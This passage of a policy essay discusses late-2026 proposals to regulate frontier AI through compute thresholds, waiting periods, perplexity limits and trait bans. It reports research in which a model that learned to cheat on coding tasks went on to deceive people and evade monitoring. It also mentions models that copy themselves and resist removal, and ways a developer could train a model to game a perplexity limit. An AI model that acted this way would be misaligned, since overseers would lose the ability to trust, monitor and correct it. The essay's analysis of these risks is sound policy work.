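Gundlach and colleagues also argue that additional compute buys less and less. They use a published formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

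L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can lower. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a loss of about 1.90. Ten times as much compute lowers it to 1.84, and another factor of ten lowers it to 1.80. The second step takes ten times as much compute as the first but lowers the loss about two-thirds as much. A developer with a constant budget gets cheaper chips and better algorithms every year, so its models gradually approach the leaders' models.

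The theoretical argument is stronger than the evidence for it. The three researchers looked at real models, using parameter count as a rough measure of training compute. The gap between small and large models seemed constant or growing, and they called the result inconclusive. They are also unsure whether their theory holds once AI systems learn from data they generate themselves, because its formula describes the imitation of human text.

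The second reason is reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it therefore does not affect the loss after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, gives some of the figures, with capability measured on Anthropic's own version of the index.

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability |
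|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but o1 scored more than 15 points higher on capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any other OpenAI model in the table, but its capability was well below that of both reasoning models.

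These figures are evidence against a threshold based on pretraining alone. They are weaker evidence against the EU and California laws, which also count the compute used for reinforcement learning. The relevant measure for those laws is how much capability each additional operation adds. Transformer reports that reinforcement learning for a time gave gains comparable to those from pretraining at a tiny fraction of the cost. Companies then spent so much more on it that the costs were becoming similar. This part of the gap may therefore shrink.

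Computation at the time of use has no such limit, because no threshold counts it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that neither the EU's AI Act nor Biden's executive order covered it. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers at once might take only 10^24 when the model can reason for longer or try many times. *Frontier AI Auditing* also says that reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use have become more important relative to pretraining.

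The fourth reason is training on another model's outputs. South Korea's SK Telecom trained its A.X K2 model on 8.2 trillion tokens, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says that new synthetic data came partly from stronger open-source models. A.X K2's compute total doesn't include the compute other developers used to train those models. The report shows that the practice is ordinary, but not how much capability it adds.

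All four causes operate at once in a real model. Nobody can tell from the scores how much of V4-Pro's success comes from better algorithms and how much from distillation. A legislator who corrects the threshold for one cause will probably miss the others.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. Kumar and Manning, like the California report, treat compute as an "initial filter". Sexton calls it a workable proxy but wants a definition that officials can change, ideally one based on capability. Even Ansari, who wants rules that apply when models are used, considers training compute useful for screening them.

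Their best evidence is that compute still separates models of the same period fairly well. When Epoch AI estimated models' compute from their benchmark scores, it was off by a factor of only 2.2 on average, even though the models' compute varied by a factor of more than 50. But the comparison left out reasoning models because they may follow a different pattern.

They can also reply that the efficient models in the table trailed the leader when they came out, Kimi K2 by 7 points, V4-Pro by 12 and Kimi K3 by 5. That supports the argument that watching the largest models gives the government some warning before cheaper ones catch up.

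When it was released in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came within about a point of the record. A commenter on LessWrong guessed that it used less than 10^26 FLOP. If that is right, a model could be at the frontier by almost any comparison and still fall below the American threshold.

If the first filter selects a harmless model, an examiner can dismiss the case at the second stage, but nobody examines a dangerous model that the filter misses. So the filter's threshold should be low, and the regulator should have some way to bring in models that fall below it. The EU roughly meets both conditions, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the power to designate models below it. California's threshold is ten times as high, and the state cannot designate models below it.

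A low compute threshold creates more work because someone has to review the models it catches. A threshold of 3×10^24 FLOP, about Kimi K2's level, would cover all the models above 10^25 and an unknown number of others. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, so it could not study each of those models closely. It would need a second, quick test, probably a set of benchmarks, to decide which ones to look at first.

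## Proposals of late 2026 to limit jumps in capability

A compute filter sorts models that companies have already trained or planned. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made a more ambitious proposal to limit how far the next models may exceed existing ones in capability. Such a rule has to define a frontier that nobody has reached, which requires a baseline, an agreed measure of capability, a maximum increase, and someone to decide whether a model exceeds it.

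### A wait before a model helps build its successor

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a possible law. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI still. Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

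Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in its own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing the wait to "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Its promise, which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". That phrase sets no minimum size for the advance, so a model one point better than the last would count.

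The phrase also doesn't specify which models a new model should be compared with. Anthropic can't see the scores of its rivals' private models, so it can reliably compare a new model only with its own. That comparison also suits the purpose better, because the loop that might run out of control is inside one company and depends on how much better the new model is than the one the researchers already use.

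The best argument for a wait between models is that it slows development by a larger proportion as AI speeds up the work. If each model builds the next and a generation takes 180 days, a 60-day wait extends it to 240 days, a third longer. If AI cuts the work to 30 days, the same wait extends it to 90 days, three times as long. Nobody has to predict when AI will begin to speed up its own development, and outsiders get time to examine a finished model before it helps to train another.

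Research continues during the wait, though. Suppose a laboratory finishes a better model every 20 days. The waits overlap, so on day 60 the researchers can start using the model from day 0, on day 80 the one from day 20, and so on. They work with a model three generations old, but they still get a better one every 20 days.

Gould and Bostock expect the delay to be short because the model a company already uses is usually only slightly behind its newest. They added the wait to a simulation of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37. Amodei had hoped in his September essay that pacing might gain "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrived, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the wait would not achieve this. Their reasoning is more solid than the exact figures, which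 depend on one speculative simulation.

Häggström, a much harsher critic, assumes six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total at most 84 days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the plan a step in the right direction but thinks very low risk would require many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants a pause and an international agreement.

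Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Such a delay does not require a definition of a jump, and a regulator could check a start date more easily than an advance in capability. However, the delay applies equally to a small improvement and a huge one.

### Perplexity as a common limit

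On the day Amodei's sequel came out, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin 2026) reports that safeguards would have to be in place before each step up. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure the steps. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), he argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

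During pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token. To measure its perplexity, testers give it text that it did not see in training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The usual figure is the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same thing as the loss after pretraining:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of tokens and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the correct ones.

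Suppose the test text has four tokens, and an older model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The logarithms are −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −1.39, so the log-perplexity is 4.16 ÷ 4, or 1.04. The perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8, which means the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A newer model gave every correct token a probability of 0.5, so its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2. The lower values show that the newer model predicted the text better.

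OpenAI's real figures cover a similar range. They come from tests on the company's internal source code, according to the German report *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists most of the values in the table. The middle columns assume natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
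|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Further "transformative capabilities" |

The last row shows the frontier that Pachocki wants to control. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of his proposal. Developers would promise not to cross a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and further limits would follow. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

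### Why a single continuous score is attractive

A regulator can set a limit on a continuous score at any level and adjust it by any amount. Pretraining loss is one such score. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it has remained a good measure of progress as many benchmarks became obsolete. The loss cannot fall to zero, because no model can predict every word a person will write, but nobody knows how low it can go.

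A company can also measure the score as soon as pretraining ends, before teaching the model to follow instructions or use tools, and use it to forecast how strong the model will be after that training.

Unlike training compute, perplexity also takes account of better methods. If a company reaches 0.70 with a tenth of the compute its rival used, both meet the same limit. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. Much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to have come from using compute more efficiently.

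But a regulator can't tell from the score what a model can do. OpenAI matched abilities to scores only after it had seen the models, and the same post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, saying that nobody predicted which ability would appear at which score. Pachocki doesn't know what will emerge between 0.70 and 0.68 either. The limit would mark where experience with existing models ends, as 10^26 FLOP did in 2023, rather than a level known to be dangerous.

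Log-perplexity is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two equally good models read the same 100 words, and the logarithms add up to −117 for each. A model that splits the passage into 130 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.90, while one that splits it into 180 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.65. Only the second model would break a limit of 0.70 by falling below it.

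A fairly simple solution to this problem is to divide by the number of characters in the passage instead of the number of tokens. The companies would also need a common test text that none of them had trained on. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could produce one fairly easily.

### Anthropic's reply

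Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December, welcoming the proposal, offering to collaborate on shared measures and publishing Anthropic's loss curve. The curve runs from the first Claude in 2023 to three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released, according to 机器之心's report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A limit that applied only at release would not have covered these three models. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

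Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, relays all three of Kaplan's objections.

OpenAI's longer record supports the first objection. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and reasoning. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Pachocki's measure would therefore have been a poor guide from 2023 to 2025 and a much better one in 2026. However, OpenAI admits that the test text behind the 2026 evidence is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement.

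Kaplan also argues that a company could easily raise its model's loss without making the model any weaker. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example in which a very capable model never uses the letter Z. If the model assigns Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on ordinary text that contains Z is infinite.

A less obvious version would also work. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.70, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in a million to certain tokens that make up 1% of the test text. Each of those tokens contributes 13.8 to the total, so the average rises to about 0.83. The model would easily comply with the limit and be just as useful. Auditors who read the training code might notice, and could retrain the model briefly to recover the hidden ability. But as Larsen and colleagues concede, it may be unclear what counts as cheating. A company might have good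 technical reasons to train on an objective other than predicting the next token.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring), and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese column, cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. The risk is real, but it is a reason to limit both stages of training rather than leave pretraining unlimited.

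Kaplan therefore wants developers to track three more things besides loss:

- the model's overall capability after all its training;
- its ability to evade monitoring;
- how much AI is speeding up AI research.

The last of these is closest to the danger that worries Amodei. It is also the hardest to quantify, because a company would have to estimate how fast its researchers would have worked without AI.

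### The case for a flawed limit

Larsen and colleagues agree with most of the criticism but still favour the proposal. A limit that leaves out reinforcement learning is incomplete, but they think it would still slow development and that companies could add further limits after accepting the first. They expect auditors to catch the worst cheating. They also think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, so they do not expect a limit on perplexity to last by itself.

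Larsen and colleagues worry more about what companies would do while waiting. Researchers could keep finding better training methods without using them in a large run. When the limit rose, or a company broke it, those methods would produce a sudden jump in capability, and anyone who stole them could make the same jump immediately. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang, and would also limit research on training methods. A waiting period also creates an overhang, though a smaller one, because the company has a stronger model ready to use on the day the wait ends.

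An overhang does more harm than good only if the harm from the later jump outweighs the benefit of the time gained. A fast catch-up after a year's delay might be acceptable if researchers had used the year to invent reliable monitoring. If they had learned nothing, the delay would only have made the eventual jump larger.

### Banning traits instead of measuring steps

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with any of several "precursor" traits, so the ban does not depend on a score or a baseline model.

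A list of traits lets legislators name what they fear. A model that can copy itself to other computers and resist removal gives people reason to worry, whatever its perplexity, training compute or rank among other models. A ban on the trait would cover a cheap model from an unknown company as well as an expensive one from OpenAI, and it would keep its meaning when training methods changed.

The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI. A ban based on any trait that comes in degrees can have this problem. A law against AI that "contributes to the design of more capable AI" would immediately ban the models that companies already use in AI research. A law against only AI that "designs more capable AI without human help" might cover nothing until AI was already improving itself, when enforcement would be hardest. The drafter has to choose a point between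 the two, and so must again decide how large a step to allow. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress.

### A baseline, a measure, a step and a judge

| | Amodei's wait | OpenAI's limits | A ban on traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The most capable model so far | None, once developers agree on a value | None |
| Measure | Some test of whether a model "advances the frontier" | Perplexity "and other measurements" | A test for each trait |
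| Size of step | Any advance, in Anthropic's promise | The gap between one limit and the next | None, but each trait needs a cut-off |
| Who decides | Anthropic, for its own promise | Nobody named yet | Officials and courts |

Kaplan suggests using the wider set of measures alongside Amodei's waiting period. A combined rule could, for instance, impose a 60-day wait on any model that scores at least five points higher on Epoch AI's index than the best model its developer already uses for research. The highest score on the index has lately risen by about 14 points a year, so a leading company would gain five points about every 130 days. If progress became three times as fast, it would gain five points about every 43 days, which is shorter than the wait, so it would always have at least one model waiting.

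The choice of baseline matters even in this simple rule. If a company with a research model that scores 160 trains one that scores 164, the new model is exempt and can go straight into use. The next one scores 168, four points better than the 164 model, so it is exempt too. The company could keep raising its scores this way indefinitely without waiting. The drafter could prevent this by measuring from the last model that had completed a wait. The 168 model would then be eight points above the baseline and would have to wait.

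Someone other than the developer should probably take the measurements, since a company in a race has a reason to find that its model falls just short of a step. Amodei's evaluators inside the companies could do it, or the licensed verification organisations that the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain. Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit only if there is a reasonable outside judge, and note that Pachocki does not name one.

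The judge would have a harder task under OpenAI's proposal than under Amodei's. Amodei's wait would end on a known date, whatever the evaluators had found by then, but OpenAI's perplexity limit would end only when researchers reached the milestone. The judge would therefore have to certify that a new kind of monitor can catch a model that is trying to deceive it. If the judge certified a monitor that didn't work, every developer could cross the limit at the same time.
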